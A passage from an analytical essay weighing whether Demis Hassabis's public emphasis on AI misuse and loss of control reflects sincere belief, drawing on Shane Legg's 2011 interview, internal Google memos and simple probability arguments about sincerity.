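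The most useful evidence that DeepMind's leaders believe what they say about AI risk dates from before Google bought the company in 2014. In a 2011 written interview for the online forum LessWrong, co-founder Shane Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Those are close to the two risks Hassabis names today. The interview doesn't prove that Hassabis agreed with Legg at the time, but the idea clearly did not originate with Google.

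The ban on military use that DeepMind's founders attached to the sale also suggests they cared about misuse, since insisting on it might have lost them the deal. What later happened to that promise is evidence against that. But the founders could have sincerely feared misuse and still gradually accepted having less power to prevent it.

Hassabis's tactics with governments explain his choice of remedies better than his choice of risks. He turned to an American body after Washington had rejected global governance. But he cited the same two risks to technology reporters and broadcasters as to governments. If he were choosing risks to suit politicians, he would probably say more about jobs, which voters understand and governments already have ministries to handle.

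Others in the industry share much of Hassabis's vocabulary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Yoshua Bengio uses similar wording, and an older division separates misuse from accidents, which suggests that pairing misuse with loss of control is not peculiar to Hassabis or to AI companies. Hassabis could have adopted these common categories without much thought. But the shared vocabulary doesn't limit anyone to two risks, as Amodei's inclusion of economic disruption shows.

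Not every leader at Google uses that vocabulary when talking about AGI. In the August memos, Pichai told staff that they had to "accelerate all this work" and "continue to move fast and with clear purpose". The passages Axios quotes from Kavukcuoglu's memo mention building AI responsibly and then the need for "absolute intention and velocity". Hassabis wrote that it was critical to get the next steps right so that all went well for humanity. His message is the most cautious of the three, which fits his earlier warnings against haste, but he didn't name misuse or loss of control there either. Memos about a reorganisation are unlikely to list dangers, so they are better evidence of tone than of belief. Interviews in which all three answered the same question would be a fairer test.

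Hassabis pairs misuse with loss of control mostly because the terms are widely shared and he believes in the two risks. Tactics have more influence on the remedies he proposes, and the company's interests are easiest to see in what he doesn't discuss.

### What one executive's record cannot show

Nobody can know what Hassabis would say publicly about AI risk if he had never sold DeepMind to Google. Comparing what he said as CEO with what he has said as chair is a poor substitute, because he is still Alphabet's chief scientist and has been chair for only about four months. During those months there was also news of hacks by several companies' models, including Google's, so if he sounds more worried now, his new title may have nothing to do with it.

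His answers are also weak evidence of his motives, since people with different motives would give the same answers. Suppose a sincere believer would name these two risks 90% of the time, and an executive repeating his industry's usual wording would name them 80% of the time. A listener who first thought the two equally likely would be only 53% confident, after hearing the answer, that he was sincere. Hearing the same practised answer in further interviews would add little, because the repetitions are not independent evidence.

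A decision that cost the company money would be more informative. If a sincere executive had a 20% chance of holding back a flagship model for safety reasons, and an insincere one had a 2% chance, a single such delay would raise the same listener's confidence in the executive's sincerity from 50% to about 91%. The missed dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro don't count as such a delay, since DeepMind engineers blamed the model's weak coding abilities and company sources told Axios that low morale was part of the cause.
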